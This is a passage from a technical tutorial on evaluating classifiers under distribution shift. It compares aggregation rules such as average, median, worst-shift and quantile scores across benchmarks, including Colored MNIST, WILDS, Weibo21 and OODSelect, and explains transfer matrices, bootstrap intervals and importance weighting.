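The reversed domain scores 10.0% under both rules that use only source data, so the whole drop in the average comes from the other two domains. Their scores probably fell because leave-one-domain-out validation selected networks that had learned very little. When the 90% domain is the target, for example, this rule trains on the 80% domain and tests on the reversed one, and vice versa. A network that has learned colour well scores about 10% in one direction and 20% in the other, so the rule selects a network that guesses, which scores about 50% in both.

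High accuracy on the reversed domain is possible. In experiments by Eastwood and colleagues, two specialised methods reached about 71% on it, compared with 72.1% for plain training on digits without colour.

A single dataset can also change how methods rank by average score. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to learn features on which the same linear classifier works best in every source. With test-domain validation, its published average is 69.2%, slightly above the 68.9% for plain training. IRM beats plain training by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST, which suits it because the solution is to ignore colour. Over the other six datasets, IRM averages about 69.0% and plain training 70.7%.

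#### The same results under other rules

The seven datasets contain 31 domains that serve as targets. Applying four of the rules to their published scores gives different pictures of the same change in tuning:

| Rule, plain training | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of dataset averages | 67.0 | 63.8 | −3.2 |
| Macro average over 31 shifts | 67.8 | 65.5 | −2.3 |
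| Median | 72.7 | 63.3 | −9.4 |
| Worst-shift score | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Surprisingly, the median changes most, although it is usually a stable measure. Few of the 31 scores lie between 63% and 73%, so the median drops across that range when two Colored MNIST scores fall from the middle of the list into its lower half. The worst-shift score doesn't change because the classifier fails on the reversed domain under both rules.

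The worst-shift score is also of little use for comparing methods here. With training-domain validation, it lies between 8.8% and 10.5% for all nine algorithms. For eight of them, the worst shift is the reversed domain, where 10% is far below chance. For the ninth, it is DomainNet's quick drawings, where 8.8% is about 30 times the accuracy of guessing among 345 equally common classes. A minimum over tasks with different numbers of classes can therefore reflect a hard task instead of a failed transfer. Comparing each score with its own chance level and ceiling before taking the minimum avoids this.

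### Similar averages in fake-news detection

*Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors that use a post's text and image to judge whether it is fake news. The dataset Weibo21 contains 9,074 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo on nine topics, such as finance, health and science. The detectors trained on posts from all nine topics, so the topics are groups within one dataset, not shifts to an unseen domain, but combining the scores for each topic poses the same problem.

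| Detector | Pooled accuracy | Macro average | Median | Worst topic | Best topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDFND | 88.65 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 75.00 | 97.37 |
| DAMMFND | 91.58 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 86.96 | 95.41 |
| EGMD | 91.63 | 92.5 | 91.4 | 89.66 | 96.43 |

Feng and colleagues propose EGMD, which leads DAMMFND by 0.05 points on pooled accuracy, their overall result, and by 2.70 points on the worst topic. EGMD also leads by 0.8 points on the macro average, which gives every topic equal weight, and scores higher on six of the nine topics. But DAMMFND leads by 1.8 points on the median, so the ranking depends on the rule even for these two detectors, which have almost the same pooled accuracy.

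MMDFND's pooled accuracy is 88.65%, but its accuracy varies by more than 22 points across domains, from lowest on science to highest on military news. Someone who wants to check science posts could easily miss this from the pooled figure, because science makes up only 2.6% of the dataset.

The low scores are also the least certain. Weibo21 has 236 science posts and 339 military posts, including those used for training. If a fifth of them were test posts, an accuracy of 75% on science would have a standard error of about 6 points, and DAMMFND's 86.96% on military news would have one of about 4 points. The 2.70-point difference between the worst-topic scores could then easily be due to chance. Feng and colleagues averaged five training runs, but this does not remove the uncertainty from having few test posts.

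They also built a larger dataset in which every topic has between 1,282 and 1,627 posts. MMDFND's scores on this dataset range only from 89.7% to 93.4%. More training posts on the rare topics probably helped the detector, and more test posts made its scores less noisy, but the comparison does not separate the two effects. DAMMFND's worst score was still only 85.0%, compared with 90.6% for EGMD. That difference is better evidence for EGMD than the one on Weibo21, because no topic in this dataset is very small.

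Feng and colleagues also tested a real shift by training on an older collection of Weibo posts and testing on Weibo21. On this shift, EGMD did better than DAMMFND under both rules, with a pooled accuracy of 79.4% against 76.7% and a worst-topic score of 74.8% against 70.9%.

### Choosing a rule for each dataset

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, and uses a measure for each that was chosen with experts in its field. It doesn't combine the ten results. An average would be hard to interpret, because most of the measures are accuracies but one is a correlation.

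For domain generalization, Koh and colleagues usually aim for a low average error. For sub-population shift, where only the proportions of the domains change, they usually aim for a low error on the worst domain, because a classifier can do well on average by doing well on the largest domains.

In CivilComments, a classifier labels online comments as toxic or not. Earlier work had found that such classifiers wrongly associate the mere mention of some groups with toxicity. For each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, the benchmark measures accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention it, and takes the lowest of the 16 results as the score. Plain training reaches 92.2% average accuracy but scores 56.0%. Part of that gap comes from separating the two classes, since a classifier that rarely labels comments toxic misses toxic comments whatever group they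 mention. Group DRO, which trains a network to do well on its worst source group, raised the score to 70.0%.

In FMoW, the classifier identifies land use in satellite images, and the score is its accuracy in the worst of five world regions. There are far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, so a pooled score would give Africa little weight. A classifier trained in the standard way on images from before 2013 scores 32.3% on images from 2016 and later. Including images from the later period in training raises the score to 48.6%, so the worst region remains difficult even without the shift in time.

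For poverty mapping, the benchmark computes the correlation between predicted and actual wealth separately for urban and rural areas, and uses the lower correlation as the score. If cities are richer than villages, a model could get a good overall correlation just by telling the two apart, without being able to identify the poorest villages.

For the Amazon-WILDS reviews, Koh and colleagues want consistent accuracy across reviewers, so they report accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With plain training, this is 53.8%, while average accuracy is 71.9%.

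Using the minimum accuracy across reviewers would make little sense here. The test set has about 75 reviews per reviewer, so an accuracy near 72% for one reviewer has a standard error of about 5 points. If the classifier were equally accurate for all 1,334 reviewers, chance alone would put the lowest score at about 55% and the 10th percentile at about 65%. The actual 10th percentile is far below 65%, which indicates that the classifier is truly less accurate for some reviewers.

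Some WILDS datasets use an average instead of a low percentile or a minimum. For detecting wheat heads in pictures of fields, Koh and colleagues take the mean over recording sessions, so that each session counts equally, however many images it has. For tumour detection, they report average accuracy on images from a hospital that was not in the training data.

### A quantile over domains

Eastwood and colleagues argue that domain generalization should aim for a quantile of performance across domains rather than the mean or the worst case. A classifier with a good mean can still do badly on a large share of domains. Training for the worst case can sacrifice a lot of accuracy to guard against a domain that is very unlikely to occur.

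Their definition uses the risk, which is the classifier's average loss on a domain, so lower is better. They assume that domains are random draws from some distribution, such as the hospitals that might adopt a model. The quantile risk at level α is the smallest t for which

Pr(risk on a random domain ≤ t) ≥ α

The α-quantile of the classifier's risk across domains is the median at α = 0.5 and the worst case at α = 1. At α = 0.9, the classifier's risk is no higher than this quantile on at least nine domains out of ten. The developer can therefore choose α according to how often failure is acceptable.

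The iWildCam dataset shows how much the choice matters. The task is to recognise animal species in photos from automatic cameras, and each of the 48 test domains is a camera not used in the training data.

| Method | Mean risk | Median | Quantile at 0.9 | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |

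IRM has a lower mean risk than Group DRO but does much worse on its worst camera. Compared with plain training, IRM is worse on the mean, the median and the worst camera, but better at the 0.9 quantile. A developer who accepted failure on one camera in ten would use that quantile and choose IRM.

Eastwood and colleagues also designed a training method, EQRM, that estimates the distribution of risks from the training domains and minimises a chosen quantile of it. They suggest that earlier comparisons based only on averages, such as DomainBed, may have missed real progress. The camera data only weakly supports this, because EQRM with α = 0.9 also has a lower mean risk than plain training (0.98 compared with 1.31), so an average would have shown the improvement too.

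A dataset of molecules fits the argument better. Plain training has the lowest mean risk there, 0.051, compared with 0.053 for EQRM with α = 0.99, but EQRM reduces the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16. Each domain is a group of molecules with similar structures, with only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst risk may depend on a few predictions.

A quantile requires many domains. With fewer than ten, the quantile at level 0.9 is the worst score, as it is for classifier A. Some software interpolates between neighbouring scores and would report A's 10th percentile as 69%, which A does not score on any shift. For datasets with four or six domains, Eastwood and colleagues consider comparing quantiles meaningless and report averages instead.

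Twelve shifts between four product categories are weak evidence of how often a classifier would fail on a fifth, because the twelve ordered pairs cover only four domains. The probability in the definition also holds only if future domains resemble the tested ones. Eastwood and colleagues note that this may not be true of the WILDS test cameras, whose images tend to be harder to classify than those from the training cameras.

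### The mean and the minimum

The best argument for the macro average is that it can estimate a classifier's expected error rate, which a user may want to know. If future shifts occur in the same proportions as in the benchmark, and every error matters equally, A and B will make the same number of errors in the long run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz justify leave-one-domain-out validation similarly, by assuming that the goal is to maximize expected performance over domains.

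This argument fails if the shifts are not a representative sample, as in SKADA-Bench. If we know how often each shift will occur in future, a mean weighted by those frequencies is better than one that weights all shifts equally. If A's bad shift made up 2% of future cases, A's expected accuracy would be 89.2%, the same as its pooled score in the example.

The mean is also less noisy than the worst-shift score. With 200 test examples per shift, A's mean over six shifts has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with about 3.5 points for its score on the worst shift. These figures cover only the sampling of test examples. They leave out uncertainty about how well the six shifts represent future ones, which is usually larger.

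Noise also biases the minimum downwards, because the lowest score often belongs to a shift with an unlucky test sample. Suppose B's true accuracy is 83% on every shift, each with 200 independent test examples. The lowest of six measured scores will average about 80%, and the lowest of 51 about 77%. B would look less robust on the larger benchmark even though it is equally accurate on every shift. Since adding a shift also cannot raise the minimum, worst-shift scores from benchmarks of different sizes are not comparable.

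Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the related problem of the gap between the groups of people for whom a model works best and worst. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six disparity measures they examined, including the difference between the best and worst groups, came out too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups, even when the model was equally accurate for every group. Extreme scores are partly due to chance, which biases the minimum score as well as the differences between groups that they simulated.

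For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues give a simple correction:

true variance ≈ variance of the measured scores − average squared standard error

If the true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people, sampling noise alone will give the measured scores a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The correction brings the estimated variance close to zero. With 200 examples per shift, the variance of A's six scores is 294 squared points, and noise explains only about 6 of them. A's accuracy therefore does differ between shifts, since sampling noise could not plausibly turn a true accuracy of 90% into a measured 48%.

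The bootstrap, which resamples the test examples to estimate uncertainty, requires a second correction because the resampling adds more noise. In the simulations with equally accurate groups, 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero after a single correction, but did more than 99% of the time after the second.

The minimum is still useful when a classifier has to work in every hospital or for every group of users. In that case, a mean of 83% does not make up for a score of 48%, and B is the better choice. A minimum is easiest to justify when the list of domains is fixed in advance, every domain has enough test examples, and failure in any of them would be unacceptable. The experimenter should report it with the number of shifts and the size of the test set that produced the lowest score.

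## Finding failures inside a single target set

Even a worst-shift score is an average over the examples in one target, so it can hide a failure that affects only some of them. Suppose a wildlife camera took three quarters of the target photos by day and the rest at night, and an experimenter tests three models on them:

| Model | Source accuracy | Target, day | Target, night | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
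| 1 | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 50% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 40% | 77.5% |

The models that do better on the source also do better on the target as a whole. At night the order is reversed, so someone who picks model 3 for its high scores on the source and the whole target gets the model that does worst of the three at night.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how source and target accuracy are related across more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They trained each model on the same source, tested it on held-out source data and on a target, and plotted it as one point, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical.

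For most shifts, the points lay close to a rising straight line. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and tested on a newer collection made in nearly the same way. It was 0.984 for 162 models on FMoW's satellite images. The models lost a predictable amount of accuracy on the target. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of source data moved a model along the line but not off it.

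Miller and colleagues plot accuracies on both axes after applying the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% become 0, 1 and 2. If the line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through the origin, the matching target values are 0, 0.7 and 1.4, or 50%, 75.8% and 91.9%. On ordinary axes these three points form a curve, because source accuracy rises by 34 points and then 14, while target accuracy rises by 26 and then 16.

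A simple model explains why the probit scale gives a straight line. Let each of two classes be a round cloud of points with normally distributed noise of size σ, centred at μ and −μ. A linear classifier that looks along a direction θ of length 1 then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. In the target, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise grows to γσ. This gives

probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

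With many input features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies close to a line of slope α/γ. The argument requires Δ to be independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can be far from linear if someone who knows the classifiers chooses Δ.

They also found exceptions, as Liu and colleagues later did in census data. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection at a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

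### 172 dataset pairs

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that helps a model in the source but misleads it in the target. If one species is mostly photographed in front of the same bush, a model that recognises the bush will do better on photos from that camera and worse on photos from others. If models often relied on such features, higher source accuracy should often go with lower target accuracy. Many researchers therefore inferred from the rising lines that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

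In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for such a trade-off in 172 dataset pairs from ten image tasks, using more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks. On some pairs, target accuracy rose with source accuracy. On others, the networks had nearly the same source accuracy but very different target accuracy, or all of them failed on the target, or the two accuracies had no clear relationship. They found no pair on which target accuracy tended to fall as source accuracy rose. They concluded that trade-offs may exist but are probably not very common in test sets not chosen adversarially.

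Wenzel and colleagues measured the rank correlation between source and target error, which compares only the order of the networks. They computed it separately for each pair because pooling easy and hard pairs would itself create a trend. The correlation averaged about 0.49, with each task counting equally, but this average may describe few of the individual pairs because the tasks are very different. Nearly all pairs in DomainNet and Office Home show a clear rising curve. In Terra Incognita, a set of animal photos from cameras at four locations, either nothing transfers or the relation looks random.

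All 172 correlations also use each network's average over a whole target. A falling trend in one part of a target, like the night photos in the example, would not show up in any of them.

### OODSelect

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method to search for such parts. It needs only a record of which models classify each example correctly. This record is a matrix with one row per model and one column per target example, where an entry is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model's accuracy on a subset of examples is the average of its entries in that subset's columns.

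The method fixes the number of examples, S, and looks for the subset that minimises

correlation(source accuracy, accuracy on the subset)

across models, with both accuracies on the probit scale. There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, adds a penalty of λ(S − sum of weights)² to keep the total near S, and improves the weights step by step by gradient descent. This may not find the best subset, but any subset it finds can be checked directly.

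For each dataset, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models and divided them at random into three parts. They used 60% to choose the examples, 20% to pick the best version of the search and the last 20% to compute the correlations they report.

The largest effect is in chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the target was a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across models, source and target accuracy correlate at 0.86 on the full target. On a subset of 55,000 images, the correlation is −0.60 according to one figure in the paper and −0.46 according to its detailed results. In Terra Incognita, with one camera location as the target, the correlation falls from 0.89 on all 6,122 photos to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. That subset includes infrared images and photos of partly hidden bobcats, while the photos left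 out include centered bobcats in daylight.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the threshold that Salaudeen and colleagues use. VLCS combines four photo collections covering five kinds of object. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is much less sensitive to a few extreme models.

| Target | Examples | Correlation, all | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
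|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photos | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
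| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlations. This holds for the X-rays and the online comments, but for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation on the subset is positive. A minority of unusual models probably produces the reversal in those two cases. The PACS subset is also small, and its correlation of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17. The 1,000 photos from Terra Incognita have a rank correlation of only −0.22, so their correlation of −0.77 overstates how consistently the better models do worse on them.

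Extreme models can also raise the correlation on the full target. For Terra Incognita, the rank correlation over all photos is 0.60, well below 0.89. This may help explain why Wenzel and colleagues found no clear trend in the same collection. They fine-tuned only pretrained networks, each on a single location, while Salaudeen and colleagues used three source locations and a much wider range of models, some trained from scratch.

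#### What the size of a subset means

The search can enlarge a subset by adding images on which all models do equally well, so better models do not necessarily do worse on every one of the 55,000 X-rays. Suppose that better models do worse on 5,000 images and that all models do equally well on the other 50,000. Accuracy over all 55,000 would still fall as source accuracy rises, and the correlation would be almost as strong as on the 5,000 alone.

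A correlation also measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep it is. Most of the X-rays are in the reversed subset, yet the correlation over the whole target is strongly positive, so the gains on the remaining 16,433 images must outweigh the losses. For example, if the best model leads the worst by 10 points on the full target but trails by 1 point on the 55,000 images in the subset, it has to lead by about 47 points on the rest. A reader needs the subset accuracies of weak and strong models, as well as the correlation, to judge how much harm the reversal does.

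### Can a search always find a bad subset?

With thousands of examples to choose from, an optimiser can probably make the correlation negative for whatever models it uses. The reversal usually remains on held-out models, where it would disappear if the optimiser had only exploited chance errors. Salaudeen and colleagues also separated whole families of architectures, so that all ResNets, for example, were used either for the search or for the test. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion for chest X-rays held.

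However, they held out only models, and used the same X-rays to find the subset and to report the result. The reversal therefore holds on these images for models of this kind, but the experiment doesn't show how many new X-rays from the same hospital system would behave the same way.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested random subsets. The correlation stayed positive (0.84 for 55,000 X-rays and 0.89 for 1,000 wildlife photos), so the reversal does not come from using fewer examples. But random subsets involve no search, so a closer comparison would run the same search on data built to contain no spurious feature. This would show how large a reversed subset can result from ordinary differences between images.

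They also took the images that models misclassified most often. For 55,000 X-rays this gives a correlation of 0.84, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal in the selected X-rays. The comparison is less convincing for VLCS, where the correlation is −0.23 for the 800 most misclassified photos and −0.33 for the selected ones, both with standard errors of nearly 0.2. Choosing the images whose CLIP features were least similar to the source often gave positive correlations and did not reproduce the reversals.

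Wrong labels are harder to rule out. With two classes, a model that predicts the true class of 90% of images will score 10% on mislabelled images, while a model that predicts it for 70% will score 30%. Better models do worse on mislabelled images, so the search would tend to select these images. They need not be among the most misclassified, because weak models often match a wrong label by accident.

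One result counts against this explanation. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the source, the correlation on the selected images was positive for all five image datasets they list, including 0.94 for the X-rays. Wrong labels should have hurt the better models in this group too. But the X-ray correlation would also be high if these models mostly gave the same answer to every X-ray, because the class proportions in the subset and the full target are almost the same. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness, since the models may have seen these public datasets in training.

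The best evidence for a real shortcut would be a subset with recognisable content. In the X-rays, a category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) makes up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full target. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differ significantly between the two. So the selection is not random, but the differences are modest and don't identify a feature that misleads the models. A more direct test would be to compute the correlation over all patients with a pleural condition, whether or not the search had selected them.

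For the photo collections, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which contains photos of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. They acknowledge that this approach did not give robust results. They also found that subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would. This suggests that the search is stable, but a stable search could keep returning the same mislabelled images.

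The evidence for hidden failures is therefore strongest for the X-rays and the comments, where the reversed subsets are large and both kinds of correlation are negative, and it is weak for PACS. In all the datasets, the cause of the reversal is less certain than the reversal itself.

### Benchmarks without the relevant shift

A target may also show accuracy on the line because it lacks the shift that would expose a shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show it. They conclude that these benchmarks are misspecified, meaning unsuited to testing robustness to spurious correlations.

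The reversed domain of Colored MNIST is a suitable target because, in the sources, a network that relies on colour beats one that relies on shape, but in the target it does far worse. If the target had kept the sources' relation between colour and class, the colour network would have done better there too, and the evaluation would not have revealed the failure.

A falling line can have causes other than a reversed feature. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to make the correlation negative. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower bound on the target error under these conditions.

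The argument about misspecified benchmarks is sound for finding out whether a model uses a shortcut, but it does not establish how often shortcuts do harm in practice. Someone who discards every benchmark that shows accuracy on the line and then finds trade-offs in the rest has selected for that result. Exposing a shortcut requires targets in which it fails, but estimating how common the harm is requires targets that represent real use. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which could serve both purposes because the change in the data really happened.

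### Failures by class

Accuracy for each class can show some failures inside a target without any search. Dong and colleagues report accuracy for each of the seven actions in the HAC videos of humans, animals and cartoon characters. With animals as the target, the nine methods have overall accuracies between 76% and 79%, but they recognise only 9.0% to 15.8% of the drinking videos, about as many as guessing would (14.3%). The range for drinking is 3.2% to 25.4% on cartoons and 43.4% to 58.1% on humans.

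MOOSA has the highest average over the three targets with video and sound, but the lowest score for drinking in cartoons. It recognises 3.2% of the drinking videos and 59.5% of the eating videos, compared with 11.9% and 39.3% for plain training. Dong and colleagues suggest that the two actions look and sound alike, so MOOSA may label most drinking as eating. Its overall accuracy on cartoons is still 1.4 points higher than with plain training.

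This evidence is easier to interpret than an optimised subset, because the classes existed before anyone saw the results and all nine methods have the same weakness on both targets. It also takes almost no work to produce. But it can only reveal failures concentrated in particular classes. A failure on infrared photos of every species would lower each class's score a little and might go unnoticed.

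### Hard backgrounds on new photographs

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) held out both classifiers and photographs. Li pasted objects from eight classes onto eight kinds of background. A pairing gives each class a different background, such as trucks on the sea, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings. Li divided 40 image classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy and used one half to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy. Li then tested the other half on that pairing and on 200 random pairings of the same classes and backgrounds.

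Pasting can itself confuse a classifier, so Li also pasted each object back onto its own photograph and left out classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800.

On the photographs used for the search, the hard pairing lowered the accuracy of the held-out classifiers from 49.8% to 42.4%. After correcting for the search over all pairings, the lower bound on this drop was 1.3 points, below the 3 points that Li had set in advance as the smallest drop to count. On 1,600 new photographs, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, with a lower bound of 4.2 points on the drop. This result needs no correction because the search did not use these photographs. A third set of photographs gave a similar drop.

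Two combinations of class and background account for most of the drop in accuracy. On the new photographs, accuracy was 22.9 points lower for aeroplanes in front of buildings and 13.9 points lower for trucks on the sea than with random backgrounds. Without these two classes and backgrounds, the drop was about 3 points, with a lower bound below 1.

Li also ran a search that matched individual objects, rather than whole classes, with individual backgrounds. When Li applied the same matching, position by position, to the new photographs, accuracy fell by 3.7 points less than it did with the class-level pairing. Choices fitted to single images carry over only partly to new ones, which is a reason to turn a subset found by OODSelect into a rule, such as "infrared photos", and test the rule on new images.

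The hard pairing did not reverse the order of the classifiers. Accuracy on the new photographs had a correlation with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test for such classifiers, of 0.93 for the hard pairing and 0.87 over all combinations. Of 79 pairs of classifiers in which one was reliably ahead, none changed places by Li's criterion. The weakest classifiers lost the most accuracy. A target can therefore contain a serious failure and still show accuracy on the line, so a search for falling correlations alone would miss the failure on aeroplanes in front of buildings. Li's result does not contradict the reversals in the X-rays, because the search was for low accuracy, not for a negative correlation.

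## Reporting each shift and judging corrections for covariate shift

A method that corrects for a shift can raise the average over all source-target pairs and still make the classifier worse on some of them. Readers can see this only if the results list every pair with its reference scores.

### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has one row per source and one column per target. The matrix below uses results from Sun and colleagues for ten kinds of object in four picture collections, with all the source pictures available for training. Each cell gives the source-only accuracy in percent, followed by the change with CORAL.

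| Source | Amazon | Caltech | DSLR | Webcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | 41.7 (+3.4) | 44.6 (−5.1) | 31.9 (+12.5) |
| Caltech | 53.1 (−1.0) | – | 47.8 (−1.9) | 41.7 (+4.7) |
| DSLR | 26.2 (+11.5) | 26.4 (+7.4) | – | 52.5 (+32.2) |
| Webcam | 27.6 (+8.4) | 21.2 (+12.5) | 78.3 (+8.3) | – |

Low scores throughout a column suggest a hard target, or one that resembles none of the sources. Caltech is the clearest case, with source-only scores between 21% and 42%. Low scores throughout a row suggest a weak source, perhaps one with few examples or many wrong labels. A single unusual cell suggests something specific to that source-target pair. The webcam classifier gets 78.3% on DSLR pictures but less than 28% on the other two targets, so webcam pictures are not a poor source in general.

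The diagonal is empty because Sun and colleagues did not report held-out scores for classifiers trained and tested on the same domain. In a complete matrix, each diagonal score is the source accuracy for its row and the ceiling for its column.

The diagonal also helps explain asymmetries. In the logistic regression results for reviews, books → kitchen scored 81.2% and kitchen → books 72.3%, a difference of 8.9 points. The ceilings were 90.5% for kitchen reviews and 85.5% for book reviews, so 5.0 points of the difference come from books being the harder target. The other 3.9 points come from transfer loss, as the kitchen-trained classifier fell 13.2 points short of the ceiling for books and the book-trained classifier fell 9.3 points short of the ceiling for kitchen.

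Differences in source size can cause asymmetries too. In the matrix, Amazon → DSLR scores 18.4 points higher than DSLR → Amazon. When Sun and colleagues limited training to 20 pictures per class from Amazon and eight from DSLR, the difference was only 6.7 points.

CORAL raises the average over the twelve shifts by 7.7 points, but three of them show negative transfer, with losses of 5.1, 1.9 and 1.0 points. More than a third of the total gain comes from the DSLR → webcam shift. In the experiment with fewer source pictures, CORAL improved results on all twelve shifts, so whether it lowers them depends on the amount of source data as well as the domains.

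A report that counts negative transfers should also give the size of each loss. If a method changes almost nothing, noise alone will make it score below the source-only classifier about half the time. An experimenter can set a margin in advance, such as one point, and count only larger losses.

### One row for each shift

A matrix has little room for ceilings, sample sizes and intervals, so a second table should give each shift its own row. The example shows the nine brain-signal shifts in SKADA-Bench, one per person, with about 58 test recordings each. It uses Lalou and colleagues' detailed results for CORAL and kernel mean matching, a form of importance weighting.

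| Person | Source-only (%) | Ceiling (%) | CORAL (points) | Kernel mean matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 74 | +18 | +2 |
| 2 | 51 | 61 | +5 | −6 |
| 3 | 72 | 82 | +9 | +2 |
| 4 | 49 | 52 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 39 | 41 | +6 | −8 |
| 6 | 41 | 47 | +3 | −1 |
| 7 | 62 | 75 | +11 | +2 |
| 8 | 69 | 80 | +6 | −5 |
| 9 | 54 | 61 | +2 | −2 |
| Mean | 55 | 64 | +6.7 | −2.3 |

CORAL recovers about three quarters of the average gap between the source-only classifier and the ceiling. It exceeds the ceiling for persons 1 and 5, which is plausible because a score on 58 recordings is noisy. Kernel mean matching does worse than no correction for six of the nine people.

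Each gain should have its own interval, which the experimenter can compute with a paired bootstrap. The experimenter draws 58 test recordings at random with replacement, keeps both classifiers' answers for each, and computes the gain. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. Pairing matters because the two classifiers agree on most recordings, and those recordings add nothing to the difference.

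Suppose CORAL correctly labels ten recordings that the source-only classifier gets wrong, while the reverse happens for four. The gain is 6/58, or 10.3 points, and its standard error is

√(10 + 4 − 6²/58) / 58 = 6.3 points

The interval therefore runs from about −2 to 23 points, so even a gain of ten points for one person could be due to chance. The interval leaves out variation from retraining the classifiers, because the bootstrap only resamples the test set. If several test examples come from one recording, the experimenter should resample whole recordings.

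The result is clearer across all nine people. With each person's gain as one observation, the 95% interval for the mean gain is 2.5 to 10.8 points for CORAL and −5.3 to 0.6 points for kernel mean matching.

### Importance weighting with two kinds of input

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, explain the identity behind methods such as kernel mean matching. Under covariate shift,

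average loss on the target = average over the source of w(x) × loss, where w(x) is the density ratio q(x)/p(x) of target to source

Training therefore multiplies each source example's loss by its weight and minimises the total. The identity holds only if P(Y|X) stays the same and every target input is possible in the source. The developer has to estimate w, for instance with a domain classifier.

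The earlier example of easy and hard inputs gives these weights for 1,000 source examples:

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Source examples | 900 | 100 |
| Share of source | 90% | 10% |
| Share of target | 20% | 80% |
| Weight of each example | 0.22 | 8 |
| Total weight | 200 | 800 |

The weighted source has the target's proportions, but 100 examples now carry 80% of the weight. The effective sample size is

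(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.22² + 100 × 8²) ≈ 155

So a weighted average over these 1,000 examples is about as noisy as an unweighted one over 155. If only 1% of source inputs were hard, the ten hard examples would each have a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would be about 16.

Lu and colleagues note that high-variance weights can make the trained classifier unstable. A common remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.47 and 2.83, and the effective sample size rises to 500. However, hard inputs then have 40% of the total weight instead of 80%, so the classifier is trained for a mixture between source and target.

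*Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* gives the same reason why importance weighting often does poorly on small datasets or when source and target overlap little. For books → kitchen, it instead proposes a correction for each word. A classifier trained on book reviews may rely on "interesting" and "insightful", which hardly ever appear in kitchen reviews. Randomly deleting such words during training makes the classifier rely on others, and every source review still contributes. The method assumes that a word keeps its meaning, so it would not help with "lightweight".

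Weighting also helps little if the classifier can already fit both source and target inputs. Lu and colleagues explain that covariate shift undermines ordinary training when the model is so limited that a good fit on the source is not a good fit on the target.

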